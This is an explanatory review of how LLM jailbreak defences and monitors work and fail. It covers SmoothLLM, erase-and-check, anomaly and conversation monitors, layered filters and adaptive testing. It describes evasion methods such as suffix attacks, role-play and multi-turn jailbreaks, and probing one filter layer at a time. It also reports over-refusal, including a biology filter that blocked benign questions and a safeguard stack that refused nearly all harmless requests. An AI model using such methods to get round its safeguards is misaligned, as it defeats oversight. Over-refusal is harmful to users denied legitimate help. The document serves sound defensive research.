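SmoothLLM tests whether a prompt still works after some of its characters are randomly changed. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found in *SmoothLLM* that GCG strings are fragile, and that changing 10% of their characters could reduce their success rate to below 1%. Their defence makes N copies of a prompt, randomly changes a small share of the characters in each, and has the model answer them all. A separate program then judges whether each answer is harmful. The system returns one of the answers from the majority, so the user gets a refusal if most of the copies led to refusals.

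Let α be the probability that one damaged copy fails to produce a harmful answer. The probability that the user gets a safe answer is:

P(safe) = Σ C(N, t) × αᵗ × (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N

C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. If α is 0.8, three copies give a safe answer 89.6% of the time and five copies 94.2%. If α is 0.3, three copies give a safe answer 21.6% of the time and five copies 16.3%. Voting makes the more likely result even more likely, so extra copies help only if random damage usually breaks the attack.

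To calculate α, Robey and colleagues assume that the attack depends on a string at the end of the prompt that stops working exactly when at least k of its characters are changed. They call such a string "k-unstable" and acknowledge that this is a simplification. The formula's guarantee covers only k-unstable strings, so applying it to a given attack requires showing that the attack uses one.

With more than six copies, SmoothLLM reduced GCG's success rate from 98% to below 1% on Vicuna, an open model, and from about 51% to below 1% on Meta's Llama 2. It also reduced the success of PAIR, in which one language model writes readable jailbreaks against another, by 60% across four models. That is a useful reduction for an attack the guarantee doesn't cover, but many attempts still succeed.

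The defence multiplies the computation needed to answer by N, and the damaged prompts lead to worse answers. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) proposes rewording each copy, for example by paraphrasing it, so that harmless prompts keep their meaning. This assumes instead that an attack stops working when the same meaning is expressed in other words.

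### Erase-and-check and what its certificate covers

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) describes a defence that deletes parts of the prompt instead of changing them. In the simplest version, a safety filter checks the whole prompt, then the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to a limit of d deleted tokens. If the filter flags any of these, the system flags the prompt. Suppose an attacker adds five tokens of gibberish to the end of a harmful request. After five deletions, the filter checks only the original request, so the system will flag the prompt if the filter recognises that request as harmful.

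The certificate follows directly from this. For harmful requests P from a given collection:

detection rate of erase-and-check on P + suffix ≥ detection rate of the filter on P, for every suffix of at most d tokens

This guarantee holds for every suffix up to the limit, including any that an attacker designs with full knowledge of the system. A developer can find the guaranteed detection rate by testing the filter on plain requests alone. Kumar and colleagues instructed Llama 2 to act as the filter, and it detected 92% of 520 harmful requests. DistilBERT, a much smaller model that they trained for the task, detected all 120 in its test. Without the deletions, an attack using 20 extra tokens reduced DistilBERT's detection rate to zero.

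The certificate does not cover suffixes longer than d, requests that the filter misses even in plain form, or requests that the attacker has rewritten so that no deletion reveals the plain form. It also does not limit false alarms, which become more likely with each extra version of the prompt that the filter checks. In practice, the suffix variant labelled at least 97% of harmless prompts correctly.

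Kumar and colleagues also offer certificates for extra tokens elsewhere in the prompt, but these require more computation. If the attacker can insert tokens anywhere, the system has to try every combination of deletions. With up to six deletions, checking one prompt took an average of 28 seconds. A faster version that checks a random 30% of the shortened prompts detected over 90% of attacks in the suffix test, but it provides no certificate.

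### Distance from normal activations

An anomaly detector can also use the model's activations. Unlike a probe, it doesn't need examples of harmful requests. The developer records the activations for many ordinary prompts, then calculates their mean, μ, and their covariance matrix, Σ. The matrix describes how much each activation varies and which ones tend to vary together. (Here Σ is a table of numbers, not a sum.) For a new prompt with activations a, the Mahalanobis distance is:

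D(a) = √[(a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)]

Suppose two activations each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.8. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are the same straight-line distance from the average, but D is about 2.1 for (2, 2), which fits the usual pattern, and 6.3 for (2, −2), which breaks it. The detector flags prompts whose D is above a threshold.

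The method assumes that ordinary prompts form a single cloud and that attacks fall outside it. Both assumptions are doubtful for a general chatbot. Its ordinary traffic includes tax questions, Welsh poetry and computer code, which may form several separate clouds, and a harmless question on a rare subject may be far from all of them. A fluent request for dangerous chemistry may be close to chemistry homework. The method also needs a lot of data, because it must estimate about 12.5 million distinct values in the covariance matrix for 5,000 activations.

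### Conversations, accounts and traffic

When an attacker spreads a harmful task over several innocent-looking messages, a detector can add up the weak evidence in each. The cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, keeps a running total:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + s_t), with an alarm when S_t passes a threshold

The total starts at 0. The score s_t is positive if turn t looks more like part of an attack than part of an ordinary conversation, and negative if it looks more ordinary. In this invented conversation, the threshold is 2:

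| Turn | Score, s_t | Running total, S_t |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| 4 | −0.2 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 2.6 (alarm) |

No single turn scores above 2, but the total exceeds 2 by the fifth turn. The total can't fall below zero, so an attacker gains nothing by starting with a long harmless chat.

The statistician Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that, for a fixed rate of false alarms, this rule comes close to the shortest possible worst-case delay before an alarm. His theorem applies only if scores average below zero in ordinary use and above zero once an attack begins. If an attacker's polite messages get the same scores as anyone else's, the total stays near zero during the attack.

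A company can also score how unusual an account's activity is over days or weeks, based on the number of requests, repeated wording or earlier flags from content filters. It can compare accounts too, for example to find a group that sends the same unusual questions. Both methods depend on attackers' traffic being different from other customers' traffic. An attacker who asks a few questions from each of several accounts may look normal, and an honest researcher who runs a large automated test may look unusual.

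There is little public evidence of how well this works. Clymer and colleagues' system of bans is hypothetical. Anthropic has assessed its own offline classifiers favourably, but that assessment concerns the content of exchanges more than patterns of traffic. Outsiders would struggle to measure what share of malicious accounts goes undetected, because they would need the company's logs and some way of knowing which customers were malicious.

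### The 2026 audit

In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested six defences against harmful requests written in ordinary, fluent language. They identified the assumption each defence depends on and, before inspecting the results, predicted how those results would look if the requests violated it. The six defences did not include activation distance or account monitoring.

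The researchers ran six open-weight models, which anyone can download, on their own workstation: Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-R1 32B, Microsoft's Phi-4 14B, IBM's Granite 4.1 30B, the Allen Institute's OLMo 3.1 32B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B. People who run such models themselves don't get the filters and abuse monitoring that a company provides with its online service, so a defence applied to the input may be the only one they have.

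Five of the defences faced 100 single-message jailbreaks, including role-play and hypothetical scenarios, mostly from public sources. Nobody had tuned these prompts against the defences, so this was a fairly gentle test. The guard model Llama Guard 3 judged the answers, and three people checked some of its labels. Without any defence, four models refused all 100 prompts, so the table shows the other two separately:

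| Defence | Premise about the attack | Success on Phi-4 | Success on Granite 4.1 | Average over six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 24% | 56% | 13.3% |
| SmoothLLM | Changing a few characters breaks it | 38% | 49% | 15.2% |
| Erase-and-check | Deleting the end exposes a plain harmful request | 20% | 43% | 13.2% |
| Self-denoised smoothing | Hiding 30% of the tokens and having the model fill them in removes it | 36% | 28% | 10.7% |
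| Semantic smoothing | Rewording breaks it | 32% | 62.5% | 16.0% |
| Perplexity filter | It is statistically unusual text | 11% | 52% | 11.5% |

No defence gave consistent protection. The perplexity detector never fired at any of its five thresholds, because the jailbreaks were at least as predictable as ordinary text. A threshold low enough to catch them would also have flagged most harmless prompts. Rewording the prompts preserved their meaning, including the harmful request. Filling in hidden words often restored the attack, since the missing words in a role-play scene are easy to predict from the visible ones. That method halved Granite's failures, the clearest improvement in the audit, but Phi-4 did worse with it.

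Pratap and colleagues also conclude that defences can make a model less safe, but their evidence for this is weaker. Their main example is SmoothLLM, which raised the attack success rate on Phi-4 from 24% to 38%. The p-value was about 0.03, but the audit made 30 such comparisons without correcting for their number, so one or two results like this could easily arise by chance. The attack success rate on Gemma was 0% without a defence and 5% in the perplexity test, even though a filter that only blocks prompts can't make a model comply more often. At least some of the differences in the table must therefore come from variation between runs or errors by the judge.

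The erase-and-check result is also hard to interpret. As predicted, the overall success rate was the same whether the researchers deleted 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt. But they also report 283 tests in which every shortened version was unsafe, and count 91 of these as jailbreaks that the defence missed. Kumar and colleagues' algorithm flags the whole prompt if the filter flags any version of it, so if "unsafe" means that the filter flagged the version, the defence should have caught all 91. The audit may have tested something different from the original method.

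The audit tested the sixth defence, a conversation monitor, on 6,000 attacks that spread a harmful task over four messages. Of these, 2,526 (42%) succeeded. Success ranged from 5% on OLMo to 76% on DeepSeek-R1, which had refused every single-message attack. The monitor raised an alarm in only 306 of the successful attacks (12%) and in 523 of the other 3,474 conversations (15%). The audit counts the latter as false alarms, but those conversations appear to be failed attacks rather than ordinary chats, so the 15% doesn't measure how often the monitor would flag an innocent user. Because the two rates are so close, alarms had almost no connection with whether an attack was succeeding.

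The auditors also tested their own version of the monitor. The original design, which its developers reported as 93% successful on their own benchmark, did not specify how to combine evidence across turns. Pratap and colleagues chose the cumulative-sum rule, and scored half of the conversations with a keyword search and the other half with a language model. They published only the combined results, so the low detection rate could be largely due to a poor keyword search.

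### Guarantees that don't apply and claims that fail

The three theorems remain correct, but they don't protect against these attacks. SmoothLLM's guarantee covers k-unstable strings, and erase-and-check's covers short additions to a request that the filter already recognises. Neither covers a role-play scene that carries its harmful meaning throughout. Lorden's theorem requires scores that rise during an attack, and in the audit they mostly didn't.

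Semantic smoothing and self-denoised smoothing have no such guarantee against jailbreaks. The evidence for them is that they stopped particular attacks in tests, including GCG and PAIR. The audit did not repeat those tests, so the published numbers may well be right. But its results contradict the broader claim a buyer might infer from those numbers, that rewording or reconstructing a prompt stops jailbreaks in general. Perplexity filtering also has only empirical support, but Alon and Kamfonas had already reported in 2023 that their detector missed every handwritten jailbreak in its test.

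A formal guarantee is still useful to a developer because it depends on a condition she can check before relying on the defence. With erase-and-check, she can collect the attacks she expects and test whether deleting up to d tokens from each leaves a request that her filter flags. If a defence is supported only by test results, she has to work out why it succeeded and whether the same reason applies to the attacks she faces.

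## Error rates: thresholds, rare attacks and overlapping layers

When a developer lowers the threshold at which a filter acts, the filter catches more attacks but also flags more harmless requests. An invented filter might behave like this:

| Threshold | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20% | 0.005% |
| 0.7 | 5% | 0.05% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.6% |
| 0.3 | 1% | 5% |

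The best row depends on how costly each mistake is. If the developer can estimate the probability P that a request is harmful, blocking it is worthwhile when:

P × cost of a miss > (1 − P) × cost of a false alarm

A developer who considers a miss 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm should block any request with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful. Almost all the requests just above that threshold will be harmless, which is one reason weapons filters block so many harmless questions.

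Researchers often summarise a filter's performance across all thresholds with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect filter gives 1. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, trained a probe with an AUROC of 0.93. They set its threshold to flag about 1% of a collection of general instructions, but the same threshold flagged 26% of the harmless requests in a benchmark that pairs each harmful request with a harmless counterpart. A false-positive rate therefore applies only to one threshold and one kind of traffic, and a developer has to measure it again if either changes.

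### When attacks are rare

Even a very low false-positive rate produces many false alarms when nearly all traffic is harmless. Take the second row of the table, and suppose that 100 of 10 million requests are harmful:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | about 5,000 | about 5,095 |
| Not flagged | 5 | about 9,994,900 | about 9,994,905 |
| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |

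Only 95 of the 5,095 flags are right, or 1.9%. In general, if b is the share of requests that are harmful (the base rate), c the share of harmful requests that the filter catches, and f its false-positive rate, then:

share of flags that are right = bc / (bc + (1 − b)f)

Catching more attacks barely raises the share of flags that are correct. Even if the filter caught all 100 attacks, less than 2% of its flags would be correct. To make half of the flags correct, the developer would have to reduce the false-positive rate from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 105,000.

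Whether this matters depends on what a flag triggers. Falling back to a weaker model is a tolerable response to a mistaken flag, but if each flag led to a ban, the developer would ban about 53 innocent users for every guilty one (assuming that each request came from a different person). A second check that confirmed 95% of the true flags and only 1% of the false ones would leave about 90 true flags and 50 false ones, so 64% of the remaining flags would be correct. However, the system would then act on about 90 of the 100 harmful requests instead of 95.

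The developer can't find the misses by reading ordinary traffic. The five missed requests are among almost 10 million unflagged ones, so a team that read 10,000 of those at random would have about a 0.5% chance of seeing at least one. Developers therefore have to estimate miss rates from test sets and red-teaming, where they know which requests are harmful. They also don't know the base rate of harmful requests in their traffic, because they can count only the ones they find.

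### What a test without failures proves

A test is a sample, so luck affects the measured rate. If a filter misses 5 of 100 attacks, its measured miss rate is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 11%. If it misses 50 of 1,000, the measured rate is the same but the interval narrows to about 3.8–6.5%. Intervals computed this way contain the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests.

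A filter that stops every attack in a test may still have a miss rate above zero. If its true miss rate is p, the probability that it stops n independent attacks in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The "rule of three" finds the value of p at which such a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 attacks without a miss, a true miss rate of up to about 1% remains plausible. To claim a rate below 0.1%, a developer needs about 3,000 attacks without a miss. A single miss among them raises the upper limit to about 0.16%.

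Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Llama 2, and none of their 300 attacks succeeded. They rightly report that they found no successful attack within their search budget, and do not claim a success rate of zero. Even an upper limit of 1% on the success rate would be too low, because the 300 attacks were three runs at the same 100 harmful tasks. An attack that fails on a task once is more likely to fail on it again, so the attempts are not independent. If the repeated runs added no information, only 100 attempts would count and the limit would be 3%.

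The rule of three also assumes that the test attacks are a random sample of the attacks the filter will face. Real attackers choose their attempts, discard the ones that fail and repeat the ones that work. If one prompt in a million gets past a filter, a random test of 10,000 prompts has a 99% chance of finding no failure. An attacker who finds that prompt can use it every time and share it with others. The rule doesn't measure how hard such a prompt is to find, which is what limits the attacker.

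Alotaibi and Ahmed's results show how wrong an estimate from the rule can be. They tested a windowed filter for improbable text, of the kind described in the previous section, on 100 harmful requests with a gibberish string attached. It blocked all 100, so under the rule its miss rate would be at most 3%. When they replaced the gibberish with fluent text, the filter missed all 100 requests.

Their guard model was much stronger, but its results also depended on the attack. An automated search that recombined stock sentences around each request succeeded in 3% of attempts (confidence interval 1.6–5.6%). A second attack, in which a language model rewrote the request itself, succeeded in 19% (15–24%). The second attack tried about a thirtieth as many candidate prompts, so a larger search can't explain its higher success rate. Each interval reflects only chance variation within one kind of attack,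 so another kind could have a success rate outside both intervals.

### Claude Fable 5's biology filter

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it accepted false alarms to avoid misses by using a filter that blocked almost all biology questions. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, the company concluded that the underlying model fell short of its threshold for help with novel biological weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It added the filter to the narrower weapons classifiers it already used, and warned users in its launch post that the safeguards were "stricter than would be ideal".

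NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026) collected users' complaints from early July, when the model returned after a suspension. The flagged subjects included caterpillar metamorphosis, mitochondria and open questions in cancer research. The product's notice described the safeguards as "intentionally broad right now". According to The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe': Anthropic reopens biology on its top model*, some sessions stopped mid-task. Developers who used the model through Anthropic's programming interface got no substitute answer by default, because the automatic fallback was optional there.

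Two outside testing companies measured rates, which complaints on social media don't provide. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly on science questions. Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

In August Anthropic replaced the filter. Over several weeks it rewrote the constitution to describe permitted uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier. Fable 5 could then help with lab results, symptoms and school biology, while requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5. Anthropic says this revision reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%.

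Moving the threshold alone could also have reduced fallbacks, but with more misses. A filter that better separates harmful from harmless requests can reduce both kinds of error. Anthropic says the new classifier is better at telling benign requests from dual-use ones, but its diagram of the change also shows the boundary moving into the "safety margin" of requests that are very likely benign. The company therefore appears to have both improved the filter and accepted a smaller margin.

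There is little evidence that misses did not rise. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content, but the announcement doesn't describe the test or give a miss rate for either version. The 85% figure doesn't measure misses either. If the old filter caused 1,000 fallbacks, two of them on dangerous requests, and the new one causes 150, the reduction is 85% whether the new filter catches both dangerous requests or neither.

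There is also reason to expect that the miss rate rose somewhat. A filter that blocks almost all biology will rarely miss a plainly worded request about a dangerous pathogen, so a narrower filter can do little better on such requests and may do worse. For disguised requests, the retraining could have changed the miss rate in either direction. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released in September with the same biological safeguards, has a section on attempts to defeat the cyber filters, as does the card for Fable 5, but neither has an equivalent section for biology.

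A convincing test would run the old and new filters on the same harmful requests, some plain and some disguised, all absent from both filters' training data. Testers would count the requests that only the old filter caught and those that only the new one caught. If the new filter missed none of 3,000 requests that the old one caught, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 0.1% on the rate of new misses among similar requests.

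Anthropic could also examine real requests that the old filter would have flagged and the new one allows, since any new miss in ordinary traffic must be among them. If specialists read a random sample of 3,000 and found nothing dangerous, they could conclude that at most about 0.1% of these requests were dangerous. Up to about 1,000 in a million could still be dangerous. Neither test would cover attackers searching for gaps in the new boundary. For that, Anthropic would need red teams of similar skill to attack each version for the same length of time.

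When the broad filter misses an attack, the older weapons classifiers or the model's own refusals may still stop it. But a filter's error rate applies only to the traffic it checks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in filtering that ended in April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the gap in a risk report that August. If a filter runs on 90% of harmful requests and misses 5% of those, a test of the classifier alone would give a miss rate of 5%, but the overall miss rate is 10% + (90% × 5%), or 14.5%.

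### Attackers can also force false alarms

A developer who measures false alarms on ordinary traffic also assumes that nobody is trying to cause them. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, dropped that assumption for guard models that check images. In their scenario, an attacker alters harmless photographs very slightly and posts them online. When people download one and include it in an ordinary request, the service refuses to help them.

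The researchers altered photographs of everyday scenes from two public collections, changing each colour value by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, which they judged too little for people to notice. This made the guard model's internal representation of a harmless picture resemble its representations of many unsafe ones. They tested four openly available guard models with questions they had not used to create the alterations. The guards wrongly flagged 76–86% of the altered pictures, depending on the model and the collection, compared with less than 1% of the originals.

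Shi and colleagues could also choose which kind of harm the filter falsely reported. In about 81% of cases, they made Meta's Llama Guard 3 Vision label a harmless picture as violent crime. Ordinary image processing gave only partial protection. At a smaller limit of 8 steps, compressing the pictures reduced the attack's success rate from 78% to 71%, and smoothing them reduced it to 61%.

The attack needs full access to the guard model's weights. Pictures made for one guard fooled the others less than 4% of the time, so the study gives little reason to think the attack would work against a filter whose weights are private. The danger is greater for services that use a downloadable guard model, especially if they suspend accounts after repeated flags. An attacker could get innocent people suspended, or produce so many false alarms that reviewers overlook the real ones.

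### Two filters are often less than twice as good

Developers add layers in the hope that one will catch what another misses. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks and their errors are independent, both miss the same attack only 1% of the time. When the errors correlate, the joint miss rate is:

p² + r × p(1 − p)

Here p is the miss rate of each filter, and r is the correlation between their misses. r is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both filters miss exactly the same attacks. With p = 0.1 and r = 0.5, the share of attacks that both filters miss is 0.01 + (0.5 × 0.09) = 0.055, or 5.5%. The second filter nearly halves the miss rate, but it still lets through 55% of the attacks that got past the first.

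Two filters that work in completely different ways can still make correlated errors, because some attacks are harder to catch than others. Suppose both filters catch every easy attack and each misses half of the hard ones, independently of the other. If 20% of attacks are hard, each filter misses 10% of all attacks. A quarter of the hard attacks, or 5% of all attacks, get past both filters, which is five times the 1% expected if the filters' errors were independent across all attacks.

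Alotaibi and Ahmed argue that people who recommend layers have rarely measured this overlap, and that "failing together" can mean three things. Behaviour-level co-vulnerability means that the same harmful task succeeds against both safeguards when each is attacked separately. Prompt-level co-failure means that the same prompt gets past both, which is the situation the formula describes. The assembled-stack residual is the success rate of attacks on the complete system.

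These quantities can differ widely. An attacker seeking instructions for a crime might get a fluent prompt past a perplexity filter and a strangely worded one past a guard model. Both safeguards are then vulnerable on that task, but neither prompt would get past the two together, because each safeguard would block the prompt that beat the other.

Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna, a small model that is easy to jailbreak. The safeguards were the windowed text filter, a simpler detector of odd tokens, a guard model, two probes at different depths of the network, a system prompt that encouraged refusal, and a version of SmoothLLM. They tested each safeguard three times with an automated attack on 100 harmful tasks.

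They also ran the attack three times with no safeguards, as a control. Success in one unprotected run correlated with success in another at 0.62, because some tasks are easier to get Vicuna to do. Among pairs of safeguards that did not include the guard model, the correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. None was distinguishable from the control, and by one estimate task difficulty accounted for 71% of the average correlation. The safeguards did not fail independently, but the experiment couldn't show that any two shared a particular weakness.

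When every safeguard faced the same 800 attack prompts, several did almost nothing. The text filter and one probe blocked none, the odd-token detector blocked 7, the other probe blocked 30, and the guard model blocked 786. The two that blocked nothing had a correlation of exactly 1, because Vicuna answered as if it were unprotected in both cases. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore recommend including the unprotected model in any such comparison.

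A high block rate can also be misleading. When the test was repeated with Llama 2, which refuses more readily, the second probe blocked 514 of 800 prompts but had almost no effect on how many attacks succeeded, because most of the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway.

Finally, they attacked safeguards in combination. Each prediction in this table is the share of tasks on which the attack succeeded against every safeguard in the combination when each was tested separately. Without any safeguard, the attack succeeded on 74% of attempts.

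| Safeguards around Vicuna | Predicted attack success | Measured attack success | Success against the best member alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text filter and odd-token detector | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Both probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| One probe and the refusal prompt | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| Odd-token detector and SmoothLLM | 59% | 66% | 65% |
| All except the guard model | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| All seven | 2% | 2% | 3% |

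No pair of layers did better than its stronger member alone. Six weak layers together gave some protection, though less than the separate tests predicted, and the guard model provided nearly all the protection in the full set. An attacker gains a further advantage if the system reveals which layer blocked a request, because he can then work on defeating one layer at a time.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between prediction and measurement to interactions among the safeguards, but the randomness of the attack could explain much of it. The formula above predicts that two unprotected runs, each with a success rate of 74% and with a correlation of 0.62 between them, will both succeed on the same task only about 67% of the time. That is close to the predictions for three of the four pairs, even though no safeguard is involved. Under either explanation, combining the results of separate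 tests makes a set of layers look stronger than it is.

The experiment has limited relevance to the largest commercial systems because both target models were small and several years old, each attack used a single message, and most of the safeguards were weak. The method also gives the least information about strong filters. The guard model failed so rarely against the main attack that its correlations with the other safeguards were close to zero, regardless of any weaknesses they shared.

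Layers also add false alarms, but overlap between them reduces the total. If two filters each flag 0.05% of harmless requests and never flag the same one, together they flag 0.1%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they flag about 0.075%, because many of the mistaken flags fall on the same requests.

In the experiment, interactions between the layers cancelled that benefit. Without safeguards, Vicuna refused 8 of 100 harmless requests. When the seven safeguards were tested one at a time, 60 of the requests were refused in at least one test. With all seven in place, the system refused 83, including 23 that had not been refused in any of those tests. The refusal prompt and SmoothLLM both change how the model answers, and together they produced refusals that neither produced alone. The full system also refused 398 of 400 harmless requests from a separate benchmark for excessive refusal.

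## Testing against attackers who adapt

Many published scores for filters come from static attacks, which are prompts collected in advance that don't change in response to the filter. Static tests are easy to run and repeat, but a filter can do well on one because it has learned what that collection looks like. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) looked for this effect by running ten openly available guard models on 1,445 prompts in 21 categories. Of these prompts, 1,300 came from public collections, including jailbreaks from real use and 500 ordinary conversations. The other 145 were new, and over half presented the request as part of a job, such as a research project or a company's security review.

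Each guard saw each prompt once. Accuracy here is the share of prompts on which the guard was right, either because it flagged a harmful prompt or because it passed a harmless one. The table shows six of the ten:

| Guard model | All prompts | Public prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B (Alibaba) | 85.3% | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard 7B (Allen Institute for AI) | 82.8% | 87.1% | 41.5% |
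| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B (IBM) | 81.0% | 84.8% | 46.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B (Meta) | 59.9% | 60.9% | 51.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B (IBM) | 55.5% | 56.2% | 49.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B (Meta) | 48.4% | 51.1% | 24.8% |

Qwen3Guard performed best on the public prompts, but on the new prompts it did worse than four other guards, including a Llama Guard model one-eighth its size.

Some of these drops are smaller than they look because harmless prompts made up about 38% of the public set but 7% of the new one. A guard that passes nearly everything, as Llama Guard 3 8B does, therefore scores much better on the public set. Young's totals imply that Llama Guard caught about 22% of the harmful public prompts and between 19% and 27% of the harmful new ones, so it may not have got worse at all. Qwen3Guard did get worse, catching about 90% of the harmful public prompts but between 29% and 36% of the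 harmful new ones.

The labels are also open to question. Young presents one new prompt as hard to detect, but it asks which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which reads like an ordinary question from someone in IT. A guard that let it through would have been marked wrong. The paper's list of sources also wrongly adds up to 1,545 prompts, though the accuracy figures fit the smaller total. Young suspects that some guards had been trained on the public prompts, but acknowledges that the new ones may just differ in style. Either way, the public scores would have been a poor guide to choosing a guard for the new prompts.

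Even the new prompts were a static attack. When a guard flagged one, nobody rewrote it and tried again, as a real attacker would.

### What an adaptive test requires

Let S(x) be 1 if prompt x gets past the safeguards and obtains the answer, and 0 if it doesn't. For n harmful tasks, the two kinds of test measure:

static success rate = (1/n) × Σ S(the fixed prompt for task i)

adaptive success rate = (1/n) × Σ max S(x), over every prompt x that the attacker tries for task i

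An attacker who starts with the fixed prompts and then adapts will do at least as well as the fixed prompts alone. Even without adapting, repeated attempts help a lot. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, at least one of 50 attempts at a task will succeed 64% of the time (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). Real attempts at the same task are not independent, which lowers that figure, but attackers also learn from their failures, which raises it.

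Researchers worked out how to test defences against adaptive attackers using image classifiers. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference. Seven disrupted the gradients that attacks used to choose each change to an image, so the attacks failed even though images that fooled the classifier still existed. They modified the attacks and defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues defeated 13 more published defences, whose developers had already tried to test them against adaptive attacks. The main lessons also apply to filters around language models.

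A test should first state what the attacker knows and how many queries they can make. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish attackers who have the model's weights, attackers who see its numerical scores and attackers who see only its final output. The attacker's knowledge can change the result considerably. Against one defence that relied on a secret, their automated search succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defence and 95% of the time with it. The number of queries matters as much. The standard GCG attack makes 256,000 queries (512 at each of 500 steps) to produce one 20-token string.

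The attack also has to target the defence's decision rule. To defeat a filter, a prompt has to score below the filter's threshold and still get a harmful answer, so the search for that prompt must reward both. Against a windowed perplexity filter, the attacker has to keep every window below the threshold. Against SmoothLLM, the attacker needs a prompt that still works in most of the randomly altered copies SmoothLLM makes of it. An attack designed for the bare model does not account for any of these rules, so its failure reveals little about the defence.

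Testers should report the worst case for each task, counting it as a success for the attacker if any of several methods works. Suppose that two attacks each succeed on 40 of 100 tasks, with no overlap. Their average success rate is 40%, but an attacker who can use both will succeed on 80 tasks. The average understates the danger, and testers can lower the average further by adding a weak attack.

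Finally, testers have to check that the attack works. It should succeed against the model with no defence, do better with a larger budget, and do no worse when the attacker has more information. If it fails one of these checks, the most likely explanation is a faulty attack. Testers also have to set up the defence properly. In Young's study, the accuracy of Google's ShieldGemma 2B ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% depending on the template that introduced the prompt.

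### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, applied this approach to 12 published defences. Some add protective instructions to the prompt, and others retrain the model on known attacks. Four are filters, and two hide a secret signal that an injected instruction should disturb. For each defence, the researchers used the type of attack they thought most promising, choosing among gradient methods, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search and human attackers.

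For most of the defences, the originally reported attack success rate was near zero, but under adaptive attack it exceeded 90% for most of them. It exceeded 90% for three of the four filters, including Meta's Prompt Guard and Google's commercial Model Armor, and reached 71% for the fourth. Many of the successful injections looked like routine office instructions, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also have flagged a lot of legitimate text.

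These figures are more useful as evidence against the original tests than as a measure of how exposed any product is. The search against the filters had access to each filter's confidence score after every attempt, which customers of a closed service do not usually see. The researchers also allowed a large amount of computing, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. They count a defence as secure only if breaking it is cryptographically hard, so one that a cluster of ordinary processors can defeat in a day does not qualify. That is a demanding standard for a filter meant to stop a novice with $30,000. The researchers still consider filters useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

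Static tests can still show whether a known jailbreak gets past a filter again, but they can't show that the filter will stop new ones. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes running fixed tests on successive models to check whether a known problem has returned, and using AI agents to search for new problems. The same combination suits filters.

### When the attack is a conversation

People trying to extract something from a chatbot often approach it gradually. Cisco, which sells AI security products, tested 15 closed models from five companies with roughly 30,000 single prompts and nearly 7,000 multi-turn attacks, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*. Success rates ranged from about 2% to 65% for single prompts and from about 8% to 88% for multi-turn attacks, and the two tests ranked the models differently. A developer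 who picks a model by its single-prompt score may therefore pick the wrong one, as with the public prompts in Young's study.

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), a set of recommendations published in November, makes the same criticism of single-prompt tests. In one example, described by Business Standard, a user gradually presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a widowed relative find a well-off partner. Each question may look harmless, and the aim is clear only from the whole conversation. Anthropic has one AI model play the user and respond to the tested model, so the conversation can differ on each run. The tested model fails the whole conversation if it gives a single inappropriate answer.

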